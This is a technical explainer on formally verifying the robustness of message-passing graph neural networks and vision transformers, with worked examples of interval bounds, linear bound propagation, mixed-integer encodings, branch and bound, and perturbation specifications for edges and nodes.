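# Formal Verification of Message-Passing Graph Neural Networks and Vision Transformers

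## What are neural network verification, message passing and patch embeddings?

Formal verification of a neural network means proving that the network's output has a stated property for every input in a specified set, or finding an input for which the property fails. Testing a network on a thousand altered images checks only those images, while verification covers every image in the set, which is usually infinite. This is possible because a trained network is a fixed mathematical function, so a program can compute bounds on its outputs over a whole region of inputs.

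Verification of ordinary software often aims at full correctness, meaning that the program computes exactly the function its author defined. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) explains that verification of neural networks aims at narrower properties, because nobody can define "picture of a cat" mathematically. The most studied of these properties is robustness. A network is robust at an input if small changes to that input don't change the predicted class.

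Most verification tools were developed for networks that alternate linear layers, including convolutions, with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function max(z, 0). This report covers two other architectures. A graph neural network takes in a set of nodes joined by edges, such as accounts joined by payments, and updates each node using information from its neighbours, a process called message passing. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector using a patch embedding, and mixes the vectors using self-attention.

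### The verification problem

A classifier computes one score f_i(x) for each class i and predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose it assigns class c to an input x₀. The perturbation set C contains the altered versions of x₀ for which the prediction has to hold; for images, the usual choice lets every pixel value move by at most ε, independently of the others. The margin at x is the score of class c minus the highest score of any other class:

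m(x) = f_c(x) − max { f_i(x) : i ≠ c }

The verification problem is to decide whether m(x) > 0 for every x in C. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) states robustness in this form, and many other properties can be stated the same way. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2019) takes any combination of linear inequalities on the outputs, joined by "and" and "or", and translates it into a few extra layers at the end of the network. The extended network has a single output that is positive exactly when the property holds, so verification means checking whether the minimum of that output over C is positive.

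Settling that sign does not require the exact minimum. A positive lower bound on m proves robustness, and a single point of C where m is negative is a counterexample. An attack is a search for such a point, typically by following the gradient of the margin downhill inside C. A failed attack leaves the question open, because a better one might succeed. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) mentions several published defences that seemed to work until someone designed a successful attack against them. A negative lower bound is also inconclusive, because bounding methods usually allow for outputs that the network never produces, so the network may still be robust.

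A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete, or exact, if it always answers yes or no correctly given enough time. A sound but incomplete verifier sometimes answers "unknown". Under a time limit, as Tjeng and colleagues note, a complete verifier also leaves some inputs undecided, though running it longer can settle more of them. A certificate for an input is a proof that the prediction cannot change within the perturbation set.

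The code that implements a verification algorithm can be wrong even if the algorithm has been proved sound. *SoundnessBench* (2024) trained 26 networks to misclassify 206 chosen points while behaving robustly almost everywhere else, so that ordinary attacks would miss those points. A verifier that certifies a region containing one of them has a bug, and the benchmark exposed real bugs in three established verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in that year's edition of the field's annual contest, a correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. Rounding is a subtler problem, because many verification algorithms reason about real numbers while the network runs in finite-precision arithmetic. The organisers therefore re-ran every submitted counterexample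 in one fixed software environment, but they concede that points extremely close to the boundary may still fall on different sides under different software.

### Four tools on one small network

The following network, a variation on a toy example by Bunel and colleagues, is small enough to verify by hand. It has two inputs, two ReLU units a and b, and two class scores:

a = max(x₁ + x₂, 0)  
b = max(x₁ − x₂, 0)  
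f₁ = 2.5 − a  
f₂ = b

At x₀ = (0, 0) the scores are 2.5 and 0, so the network predicts class 1. Let each input vary between −1 and 1. On this square, the margin m = 2.5 − a − b is smallest along the edge x₁ = 1, where it equals 0.5. The margin is always positive, so the prediction is robust.

**Interval bounds** track a lower and an upper limit for each quantity through the network. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so a and b lie between 0 and 2, f₁ lies between 0.5 and 2.5, and f₂ lies between 0 and 2. The best guaranteed lower bound on the margin is therefore 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, which can't settle whether f₁ always exceeds f₂. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats a and b as unrelated, even though a reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1 and b only when x₂ = −1, so they can't both reach 2 at once. Albarghouthi gives the extreme case of a network that computes x + (−x), which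 is always 0. For inputs from 0 to 1, interval arithmetic returns the range from −1 to 1.

**Linear bound propagation** carries linear functions instead of numbers, which preserves much of the dependence on the input. Linear layers need no approximation. A ReLU whose input z may be negative or positive, with l ≤ z ≤ u and l < 0 < u, needs a relaxation: two straight lines that enclose its true values. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph,

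max(z, 0) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

and the lower line may be αz for any slope α from 0 to 1. Here l = −2 and u = 2 for both units, so a ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 and b ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2. Substituting these into the margin gives

m ≥ 2.5 − (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 − (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = 0.5 − x₁ ≥ −0.5.

The input x₂ has cancelled, which is just the relation that the intervals lost. The bound is a full unit better, though still negative.

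Both units have negative coefficients in the margin m, so a lower bound on m needs their upper lines; a unit with a positive coefficient would need its lower line. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, turned this rule into CROWN, a procedure that starts at the output and substitutes backwards, one layer at a time. The result is a linear function Ax + c of the input. Its minimum on a box of radius ε around x₀ is Ax₀ + c − ε‖A‖₁, where ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. In the example, A = (−1, 0), c = 0.5 and ε = 1, which again gives −0.5. Relaxing a hidden unit requires its l and u, which CROWN finds beforehand by treating the unit as the output of a shorter network. Zhang and colleagues bounded networks of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on a single processor core.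 Later versions also tune the free slopes α by gradient ascent to raise the final bound.

A zonotope is a set written as a centre plus a sum of vectors, each scaled by its own unknown between −1 and 1. Quantities that contain the same unknown remain dependent on each other, so x + (−x) is exactly 0. In the small network, e₁ and e₂ are the unknowns for the inputs, and each ReLU adds a new unknown for its error. The margin becomes 1.5 − e₁ − 0.5e₃ − 0.5e₄, whose minimum is also −0.5.

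**The mixed-integer encoding** describes each ReLU without any approximation. A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a unit y = max(z, 0) with l ≤ z ≤ u, Tjeng and colleagues add a variable d that is either 0 or 1 and impose four inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·d, y ≤ z − l(1 − d)

Setting d = 0 forces y = 0, and setting d = 1 forces y = z. Given these constraints for both units, a solver that minimises m returns the true value, 0.5, which proves the property. If d may instead take any value between 0 and 1, the last two inequalities in the example read y ≤ 2d and y ≤ z + 2(1 − d). Adding them gives y ≤ (z + 2)/2, which is the upper line of the relaxation above. Requiring d to be a whole number makes the problem exact, but also hard.

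Only unstable units, those whose input can take either sign, need such a variable. A unit with l ≥ 0 passes its input through unchanged, and one with u ≤ 0 always outputs zero. On small perturbation sets a large fraction of units are stable, which helped Tjeng and colleagues verify networks with over 100,000 ReLUs. For one handwritten-digit classifier, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, they found an adversarial example for 4.38 per cent of the test images and certified the rest. Computing l and u over all valid images instead of only the perturbation set loosened the bounds and raised the mean verification time per image on one network from 3.5 to 58 seconds.

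**Branch and bound** reaches an exact answer by first computing a quick bound and, if that is inconclusive, splitting the problem into smaller ones with tighter bounds. In the example, linear bound propagation gave an inconclusive bound of −0.5, so the verifier splits on unit a.

- If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, then a = 0 and m = 2.5 − b ≥ 0.5. This half is proved.
- If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, then a = x₁ + x₂. With the relaxation of b, m ≥ 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, whose minimum on the square is −0.5. This half is still open, and the verifier splits it on unit b.
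  - If b = 0, then m = 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.5.
  - If b = x₁ − x₂, then m = 2.5 − 2x₁ ≥ 0.5.

Every remaining case has a positive bound, so the property holds. If some case had contained a point with a negative margin, the search could have stopped there, with that point as a counterexample.

The gap between the tools also shows in the largest ε for which each can certify this prediction:

| Tool | Lower bound on the margin at ε = 1 | Certifies every ε below |
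|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | −1.5 | 0.625 |
| Linear bound propagation, zonotopes | −0.5 | 0.833 |
| Mixed-integer program, branch and bound | 0.5 | 1.25 |

At ε = 1.25 the true margin reaches zero, so no sound method could go further.

Bunel and colleagues showed that several earlier exact verifiers, including Reluplex and Planet, are special cases of branch and bound. They differ in how they bound a subproblem, how they split it and which subproblem they choose next. A verifier can also split the range of an input instead of a ReLU, which works well for a controller with five inputs but poorly for an image with thousands. In the worst case, n unstable units lead to 2ⁿ cases, so performance depends heavily on choosing splits that raise the bound quickly.

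Current verifiers combine these methods. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, which placed first of thirteen tools in the 2026 contest, runs linear bound propagation on graphics processors inside a branch-and-bound search and uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks. The runner-up, vibecheck, uses mostly the same methods and adds zonotopes. Its developers had the AI coding tool Claude Code write it over two months.

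### Message passing

The input to a graph neural network is a graph in which every node v carries a vector of features h_v. In a payment network the features might describe an account's age and turnover. A message-passing layer replaces each vector by a new one. In the form that Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025) use in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, the update is

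h_v ← ReLU( W₁ h_v + W₂ · aggr{ h_u : u is a neighbour of v } )

where W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, the same for every node, and the aggregation function aggr is the sum, the maximum or the mean, taken separately for each feature. When edges have a direction, the neighbours of v are the nodes with an edge pointing to v.

Suppose each node has a single feature, with W₁ = 1 and W₂ = 0.5. If v holds 1 and its two neighbours hold 2 and 4, the sum is 6, the maximum 4 and the mean 3, so the new value of v is 4, 3 or 2.5 respectively. None of the three depends on the order of the neighbours, which is essential because a graph has no natural order. They differ in how they respond to the number of neighbours. If v had two neighbours holding 2 and two holding 4, the sum would double, but the maximum and the mean would stay the same.

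Each message-passing layer carries information one step along the graph's edges, so after K layers a node's vector depends only on nodes within K steps. A verifier that examines one node can therefore ignore the rest of the graph. As long as the edges stay fixed, sums and means are linear operations, and the whole computation unrolls into an ordinary ReLU network. The new difficulty arises when the perturbation set also allows an attacker to add or delete edges, up to some budget.

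In node classification, the last layer omits the ReLU and outputs one score per class for each node, such as "fraudulent" and "legitimate" for an account. In graph classification, the network gives one answer for the entire graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic. A pooling step combines the final vectors of all nodes into one by taking their sum, mean or maximum, and ordinary layers may then process this vector.

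Many verification papers study a particular variant, the graph convolutional network. Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2024), in *Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features and Uncertain Graph Structure*, write its layer as

H ← D^(−1/2) (A + I) D^(−1/2) H W

followed by an activation function such as ReLU. The rows of H are the node vectors and W is a learned matrix. A is the adjacency matrix, with a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes, and adding the identity matrix I gives every node an edge to itself. D is a diagonal matrix that holds each node's degree, counting that extra edge. Written out for one undirected edge, the formula means that the contribution of node u to node v carries the weight 1/√(d_u d_v), so a node with very many neighbours does not drown out the others.

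In a graph of three nodes in a row, the end nodes have degree 2 and the middle node has degree 3, counting self-loops. The middle node therefore gives its own vector the weight 1/3 and each neighbour's the weight 1/√6, about 0.41. Deleting one edge changes the weight of the other, because the middle node's degree drops to 2 and the weights of its own vector and its remaining neighbour's both become 1/2. Some earlier verifiers used the simpler normalisation D^(−1)(A + I), in which each node takes a plain average over itself and its neighbours. Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff object that a guarantee for a network normalised this way does not carry over to the original network unless the verifier also accounts for the difference.

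### From patches to a class

A vision transformer also updates a collection of vectors from one another, but every vector receives a contribution from every other, and the network computes the weights afresh for each image. It begins by cutting the image into square patches of P by P pixels. (An image patch in this sense is unrelated to an adversarial patch, a region that an attacker may repaint.) The network lists the colour values of patch i in one long vector p_i and applies a linear patch embedding,

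t_i = E p_i + r_i,

where the learned matrix E is the same for all patches and r_i is a learned position vector. Without r_i the network could not tell a patch in the top left corner from an identical one in the bottom right. The result t_i is a token. Many models add one further token, the class token, which starts from a learned vector and belongs to no patch.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. Dividing it into patches of 8 by 8 pixels gives 4 × 4 = 16 tokens, each made from 192 numbers. Patches of 16 by 16 pixels give 2 × 2 = 4 tokens, each made from 768 numbers. Adding a class token raises the counts to 17 and 5. The contest's vision transformer benchmark uses these sizes, with small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues list one model with 16-pixel patches and two layers, and another with 8-pixel patches and three layers. Each has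 roughly 70,000 parameters, which is tiny compared with deployed models.

Each layer of the transformer has two parts, self-attention and a feedforward part. For self-attention the network multiplies every token by three learned matrices to obtain a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. The attention score between tokens i and j is the scaled dot product

s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d,

where d is the length of the query vector. Softmax then turns the scores of token i into positive weights that add up to 1:

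w_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_l exp(s_il)

The output for token i is the weighted sum Σ_j w_ij v_j. Suppose token i attends to two tokens, with scores 1 and 0 and values 2 and −1. The weights are then about 0.73 and 0.27, and the output is about 1.19. A layer usually runs several of these computations in parallel, called heads, each with its own matrices, and another linear map combines their outputs. Each head computes a score for every pair of tokens, which makes 256 scores for the 16 tokens of the finer grid and 16 for the 4 tokens of the coarser grid.

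A residual connection adds each token's attention output to the token instead of replacing the token. The feedforward part then processes each token separately, using two linear maps with a nonlinear function between them, and a second residual connection adds the result to the token.

Layer normalisation keeps the numbers in a stable range, and most designs apply it just before each of the two parts. It subtracts the mean of a token's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The standard deviation depends on the input, so the divisor varies over the perturbation set. Batch normalisation, the older alternative, uses constants fixed during training, so it is linear during verification. The models in the contest benchmark use it instead of layer normalisation to make them easier to verify.

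After the last layer, a linear map turns the class token, or in some models the average of all tokens, into one score per class. The margin is the same difference of scores as in the two-unit example, but computing it from the pixels involves products, exponentials and divisions as well as sums and ReLUs.

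## Why does a verifier for ordinary networks not carry over unchanged?

Linear bound propagation encloses a ReLU between two straight lines. Given suitable lines, this also works for other functions of one variable, such as exponentials and square roots. Two lines cannot bound the product of two quantities that both vary over the perturbation set, because the graph of z = xy is a saddle-shaped surface and its linear bounds must be planes. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) calls this difficulty cross-nonlinearity and also uses the term for the division of one uncertain quantity by another.

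Whether an operation is linear depends on what the attacker may change. A message-passing step multiplies features by entries of the adjacency matrix, so it is linear in the features when those entries are constants. If the attacker can also change edges, the entries are unknowns too, and the step is no longer linear because it multiplies unknowns together.

| Operation | What varies | Kind |
|---|---|---|
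| Sum or mean over fixed edges | Features | Linear |
| Maximum over fixed neighbours | Features | Piecewise linear |
| ReLU | Its input | Nonlinear in one variable |
| Message across an uncertain edge | Edge and feature | Product |
| Division by the square root of a degree | Degree and message | Inverse square root, then product |
| Patch embedding, queries, keys, values | Pixels or tokens | Linear |
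| Attention score | Query and key | Product |
| Softmax | All scores of one token | Exponentials, then division |
| Weighted sum of values | Weight and value | Product |
| Layer normalisation | All entries of one token | Squares and a square root, then division |

An ordinary verifier can treat the maximum as a ReLU between linear layers, because max(x, y) = y + max(x − y, 0).

### Fixed edges and unrolling

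If the edges are fixed and only the features vary, a message-passing step is a dense layer, as Hojny, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening*. For example, a graph might have three nodes in a row with one feature each, and a step might add each node's own feature, with weight 1, to its neighbours' features, with weight 0.5. This step multiplies the three features by a matrix with rows (1, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 1). The zeros mark the missing edge between the two end nodes. Stacking one such layer for each step, with ReLUs in between, gives an ordinary feedforward network.

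This translation is called unrolling. Before graph verification, researchers used it for recurrent networks, which feed stored values back into themselves at every time step. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020) describes how to make one copy of the network per time step and connect each copy to the next. The unrolled network is equivalent to the original, so a sound verifier for feedforward networks remains sound when applied to it. Unrolling a network with n stored values over t time steps adds (t − 1)·n neurons.

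Graphs can make the unrolled network very wide and very deep. The Cora citation network, a common benchmark, has 2,708 nodes with 1,433 features each, or about 3.9 million inputs. *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers* (Wu, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) studies Decima, a graph network that decides which computing job a cluster should run next. Each of its message-passing steps contains two small networks, one applied to every neighbour's vector and one to their sum, plus a residual connection. Unrolling Decima typically produced more than 100 layers, while the verifiers of the time targeted fewer than 20, and the approximation error can grow exponentially with depth.

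Wu and colleagues reduced that error by also working backwards from the assumption that the property fails. In their toy example, the input range keeps one hidden neuron between −0.1 and 1, but a violation would need a value of −1.5 or less. No input can satisfy both, which proves the property without any case splitting. So when the edges are fixed, the verifier faces the same kind of problem as it does for an ordinary network, though often a large one.

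### What changes when edges are uncertain

*Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (2025) describes the uncertain case as an incomplete graph, in which each pair of nodes is labelled an edge, a non-edge or an unknown edge. An incomplete graph with k unknown edges represents 2ᵏ possible graphs, each with its own unrolled network, so twenty unknown edges give more than a million graphs.

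Hojny and colleagues avoid building each possible graph separately by letting each node sum over all nodes and multiplying every message by a variable A_uv, which is 1 if the edge from u to v exists and 0 if it doesn't. In the first layer, these products are linear if the attacker hasn't changed the input features, because each is then a known number times a variable. From the second layer on, the features also depend on the edges, so both factors vary and the products are no longer linear. Uncertain edges also widen the bounds on each message. If a neighbour's feature lies between 3 and 5, it contributes between 0 and 5 across an uncertain edge, instead of between 3 and 5, because the edge may be absent.

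The same edge also recurs in every layer. Suppose nodes v and u hold 2 and −1, an uncertain edge a joins them, and in each of two steps a node adds its neighbour's feature to its own, with no ReLU in between. After two steps v holds

2(1 + a²) − 2a,

which is 2 whether a is 0 or 1. A verifier that gives the edge a fresh variable in each layer computes 2(1 + a₁a₂) − (a₁ + a₂) instead. With a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0, this equals 1, a value that would require the edge to vanish halfway through the computation. Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff avoid this by computing one uncertain message-passing matrix and reusing it in every layer. They do, however, let an uncertain edge have any weight from 0 to 1, and at a = 0.5 the formula gives 1.5, which no actual graph produces. That is a smaller error than the first, but still an error.

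Degree normalisation adds another nonlinearity. In the row of three nodes, if the edge a between the middle node and the right one is uncertain, the message from the left node to the middle one has the weight 1/√(2(2 + a)), which varies even though the edge between those two nodes is certain. The inverse square root is a function of one variable and easy enough to enclose, but the result multiplies other uncertain quantities. An uncertain edge changes the inverse square root most at low degrees, since 1/√d falls from 0.71 to 0.58 as d goes from 2 to 3, but only from 0.141 to 0.140 as d goes from 50 to 51. Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff suspect that this is one reason why their method verified fewer graphs in Enzymes, a dataset of small protein graphs, than in the similar dataset Proteins.

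Finally, the verifier must determine which nodes can affect the result. In a graph where every node has ten neighbours, two message-passing steps can reach 100 other nodes and three can reach 910. With degree normalisation, the verifier must account for one more step, because the weight of a message from the outermost node depends on that node's degree. For networks with two or three steps on Cora, Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff had to start with about half of all nodes on average, though they could drop nodes after each layer as fewer steps remained.

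If the attacker can only delete edges, the neighbourhood can only shrink, so the verifier can discard distant nodes in advance. It can no longer do this if the attacker can add edges, because a distant node may become a neighbour. Hojny and colleagues therefore allowed only deletions in node classification, where the benchmark graphs have around 3,000 nodes, and allowed both additions and deletions in graph classification, where the graphs are much smaller.

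### What changes inside a vision transformer

The patch embedding is linear in the pixels, so it adds no relaxation error. The same holds for the maps that turn tokens into queries, keys and values, and for the residual connections.

The first difficulty is the attention score, which multiplies each entry of an uncertain query by the matching entry of an uncertain key and adds up the results. With 16 tokens and queries of length 16, one head computes 4,096 such products. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) identifies these dot products as a challenge that classic networks do not pose. In softmax, the exponentials are functions of one variable, but the division ties the whole row together. Raising one score lowers every other weight, so a verifier that treats the weights separately loses precision. The weights then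 multiply the values, which adds a second round of products. Good bounds on softmax alone are therefore not enough, and *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) acknowledges that the products around it are also hard to express as convex optimisation problems.

Attention also spreads uncertainty much faster than message passing does. A token at first depends only on the pixels of its own patch, but after one attention layer it depends on the whole image. Shi, Zhang and colleagues call this cross-position dependency. CROWN-style backward substitution then has to store coefficients for every pair of positions, so the number of coefficients grows with the square of the number of tokens.

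Layer normalisation divides by a standard deviation that is also uncertain. For a token with entries x and −x, where x lies between 0.5 and 1.5, the mean is 0 and the deviation is x, so the first normalised entry is always x/x = 1. Interval division treats the numerator and denominator as independent and returns a range from 1/3 to 3. If the lower bound on the deviation is close to zero, the upper bound on the result becomes very large. The lower bound easily gets that small in practice, because the deviation is the root of a mean of squares, and the linear lower bound on a square is exactly 0 whenever its input may change sign.

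Shi, Zhang and colleagues measured how much layer normalisation's division by the standard deviation weakens certification in small transformers that classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews. They perturbed one word vector and compared the certified radius, the largest perturbation they could certify, with the distance to the nearest replacement word that changed the prediction. For a one-layer model with standard layer normalisation, the radius averaged 0.13 per cent of that distance. For a model trained without the division, it averaged 48 per cent, and accuracy was only slightly lower, at 91.5 per cent instead of 91.7. Removing the division therefore seems worthwhile, but the certificate then holds only for the modified model.

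### Loss of dependence

Several of these failures have the same cause. Suppose node u has two features, both equal to 2, and an uncertain edge a leads from u to v. Node v receives 2a and 2a, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is

2a − 2a = 0,

whether the edge exists or not. An interval verifier only records that a lies between 0 and 1, so each message lies between 0 and 2, and the difference lies in [0 − 2, 2 − 0] = [−2, 2]. To reach −2, the edge would have to be absent for the first feature and present for the second. If the margin happens to be 1 plus this difference, the true margin is always 1, but the interval bound is −1 and the proof fails.

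Bounds lose dependence when they omit the fact that two quantities come from the same source. The remedy is to keep the source as a variable for as long as possible. Suppose a shared factor a in [0, 1] multiplies two features, x and y, which each vary freely between 1.9 and 2.1. Interval arithmetic bounds ax and ay separately, so it puts ax − ay in [−2.1, 2.1]. Bounds that keep a give 1.9a ≤ ax ≤ 2.1a and the same for ay, so the difference lies between −0.2a and 0.2a. Since a is at most 1, this gives the exact range, [−0.2, 0.2].

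The loss compounds from layer to layer. Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff tried intervals on a triangle of three nodes with one uncertain edge and two graph layers. The resulting ranges were so large that the bounds from their own method would have been barely visible in the same plot. Their method uses polynomial zonotopes, which can represent products of the unknowns, so each occurrence of an uncertain edge stays linked to the others.

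Transformers show the same pattern. In the Yelp experiments without the division, Shi, Zhang and colleagues obtained these average certified radii, measured in Euclidean distance:

| Layers | Intervals | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 |

Each added layer shrinks the interval result by a factor of several hundred or more, and the linear result by a factor of two to three. Not all of the gap comes from lost dependence, but an approach that loses dependence this quickly is useless for all but shallow transformers.

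### An uncertain adjacency matrix beside an attention matrix

Replace the edge a by an attention weight w between 0.3 and 0.7, and let the attended token have the value vector (2, 2). The two contributions are 2w and 2w, their difference is again 0, and intervals give [−0.8, 0.8]. The resemblance is not a coincidence. Leaving out the activation function, a graph convolution and an attention head compute

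P H W and S X W_V,

where P is the normalised adjacency matrix, H holds the node vectors, S is the matrix of attention weights, X holds the tokens, and W and W_V are learned. In both cases an uncertain matrix mixes uncertain vectors. The difference lies in where the uncertain matrix comes from.

| | Uncertain adjacency matrix | Attention matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the entries | The attacker's choice of edges | The tokens themselves |
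| Possible values | 0 or 1 before normalisation | Any number strictly between 0 and 1 |
| Sum of a row | Varies with the number of edges | Always 1 |
| Across layers | The same matrix each time | A new matrix for every layer and head |

Attention therefore has more dependencies between variables that a verifier can fail to track. If two tokens both have the value 2, their weighted average is 2 whatever the weights are. But a verifier that bounds each weight separately between 0.3 and 0.7 gets a range of 1.2 to 2.8, because separate bounds leave out the constraint that the weights add up to 1.

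A verifier can also lose the dependence between scores before softmax. Suppose both scores in a row equal the same uncertain number x, between −1 and 1. The weights are then always 0.5 each, since adding the same amount to every score doesn't change them. But if the verifier keeps only a separate interval for each score, it must allow for one score being −1 while the other is 1, so a weight can be anything from 0.12 to 0.88. Even a perfect treatment of softmax can't recover the lost dependence. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) proved in *Vertex-Softmax* that their method gives the tightest sound bound that score intervals alone allow. A tighter bound has to use information the intervals discard, such as correlations among the scores or the link between scores and values, which come from the same pixels.

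Case splitting also works differently for the two matrices. Once a verifier has fixed every unknown edge, an ordinary ReLU network with constant weights remains, so splitting on edges ends after finitely many cases. A ReLU also becomes linear after one split at zero. Shi, Jin and colleagues had to generalise branch and bound for vision transformers because products, divisions and exponentials stay nonlinear after any split. Each split only narrows the gap between the function and its bounds.

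## Which properties can be specified for these networks?

A property consists of a set of inputs and a condition that the output must meet for every input in the set. For ordinary image classifiers, the set is usually a small box around one image, and the condition is that the prediction stays the same. Graph networks and vision transformers allow more choices for both the set and the condition, so two proofs about the same network can guarantee very different things.

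### Fragile edges and budgets

Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska give an exact definition of the perturbation set for a graph. They start from a directed graph with nodes V, edges E and a feature vector x_v for each node v. A set F of fragile edges lists the pairs of nodes whose connection the attacker may change. An altered graph with edges E′ and features x′ belongs to the perturbation set if it meets four conditions:

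1. E \ F ⊆ E′ ⊆ E ∪ F, so every edge outside F stays and every new edge comes from F.
2. E and E′ differ in at most Δ edges, where Δ is the global budget.
3. For every node v, the edges pointing to v differ in at most δ_v places, where δ_v is the local budget.
4. Every feature i of every node v stays within ε_v,i of its original value.

Suppose 20 existing edges are fragile, the features are fixed, and the global budget is 3. The attacker can delete no edges, one, two or three, which gives

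1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,351

possible graphs. Local budgets reduce the number further. If the 20 edges lead into five nodes, four edges to each, and every node has a local budget of 1, only 1 + 20 + 160 + 640 = 821 graphs remain. If the features may vary too, each of these graphs comes with a whole box of feature values.

Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff split the edges into fixed and uncertain ones and allow any subset of the uncertain edges to be present, with no budget on the number of changes. With 20 uncertain edges, this gives about a million possible graphs. A proof that covers all of them also proves the property for a budget of three changes. If the proof fails, the property may still hold for that budget, because changing the prediction might take ten deletions.

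*Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023) describes the attacker in more detail. It sets separate budgets for additions and deletions and limits how many nodes the attacker controls. The attacker chooses these nodes freely, but can change an edge only by controlling at least one of its ends. This describes a fraudster with three hijacked accounts better than a rule that allows changes to any three edges in the network.

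### Deletion, addition and injection

If F = E, the attacker can only delete edges. Even then, the specification must define what a node receives after losing all its neighbours, since the mean of no numbers is undefined. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska set this mean to zero.

Allowing edge additions makes the perturbation set far larger. If F contains every pair of different nodes in the Cora citation network, it has about 7.3 million fragile pairs, and a global budget of 3 allows roughly 6.6 × 10¹⁹ graphs. In their experiments with additions, Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska sampled a missing edge for each node and made only those edges fragile. The resulting certificates protect only against an attacker who adds those edges, a much weaker guarantee than protection against arbitrary additions.

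In node injection, the attacker adds new nodes with their own features, such as new accounts. The definition above doesn't cover this because its node set V is fixed. A specification can model injection by including a few isolated placeholder nodes with wide feature intervals and fragile edges to the rest of the graph. This works for node classification because an isolated node sends no messages. But in graph classification, the pooling step would include the placeholders even if the attacker never used them.

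All these changes affect the graph at prediction time. A later section covers the separate problem of tampering with the training graph.

### One node, many nodes and all graphs

The simplest output condition concerns a single prediction, either for one node or for the whole graph. A bank that classifies a million accounts may instead want to know how many predictions one attack could change. Certifying each node separately and counting the successes lets the attacker use a different altered graph against each node, even though all the predictions come from the same graph.

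Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues therefore define a collective certificate. Write [v holds in G′] for 1 if node v keeps its predicted class in the altered graph G′, and 0 otherwise. The two counts are

separate: Σ_v min_G′ [v holds in G′]  
collective: min_G′ Σ_v [v holds in G′]

Suppose an attacker can change the class of either of two accounts by deleting one edge, but the edge is different for each account. With a global budget of 1, the separate count of robust accounts is 0, because the attacker can change either account's class. The collective count is 1, because the attacker can't delete both edges. Two attacks can also be incompatible regardless of budget, if one requires an edge to be present and the other requires it to be absent.

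The difference is largest when predictions depend on small neighbourhoods, because the attacker then has to spread the budget over many parts of the graph. On the citation network Citeseer, Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues raised the average number of feature changes they could certify from 7 to 351. However, a collective certificate guarantees less about individual nodes. A certificate for 900 of 1,000 nodes doesn't identify the 900, since different attacks may leave different nodes unaffected.

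Robustness is a local property because it concerns graphs near a given one. A global property covers all graphs, for example that an account with no incoming payments never receives the label "fraudulent", whatever the rest of the payment network looks like. No perturbation budget can express this, because the graphs may have any size. The next section covers whether an algorithm can decide such properties.

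### Renumbered and symmetric graphs

An adjacency matrix lists the nodes in an arbitrary order. For example, three nodes in a row can have edges 1–2 and 2–3. Swapping the numbers of nodes 1 and 2 gives edges 1–2 and 1–3. This counts as one deletion and one addition, so a budget of 1 excludes it, even though the graph is the same.

Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, resolve this by measuring distance after the best possible renumbering π:

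d̂(G, G′) = min_π d(G, πG′)

If d counts changed edges, d̂ is the graph edit distance, the smallest number of insertions and deletions that turns one graph into a renumbered copy of the other. The predictions need the same treatment. If nodes 1 and 2 swap numbers, their labels should swap as well, so comparing the labels position by position would report an error where there is none. The definition therefore reverses the renumbering on the output before it compares. A prediction f(G) is robust if

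d_out( f(G), π⁻¹f(πG′) ) ≤ δ

for every renumbering π and every G′ within the original distance ε of G. Here d_out measures the difference between two outputs, and δ = 0 means that no label may change.

Message-passing networks ignore the order of the nodes when they aggregate, so renumbering the input renumbers the output in the same way. This means f(πG′) = πf(G′), and π cancels. An ordinary certificate for an edge budget therefore covers every renumbered copy of every graph in the perturbation set without extra computation. A network that treated the adjacency matrix as a plain list of numbers would not guarantee this.

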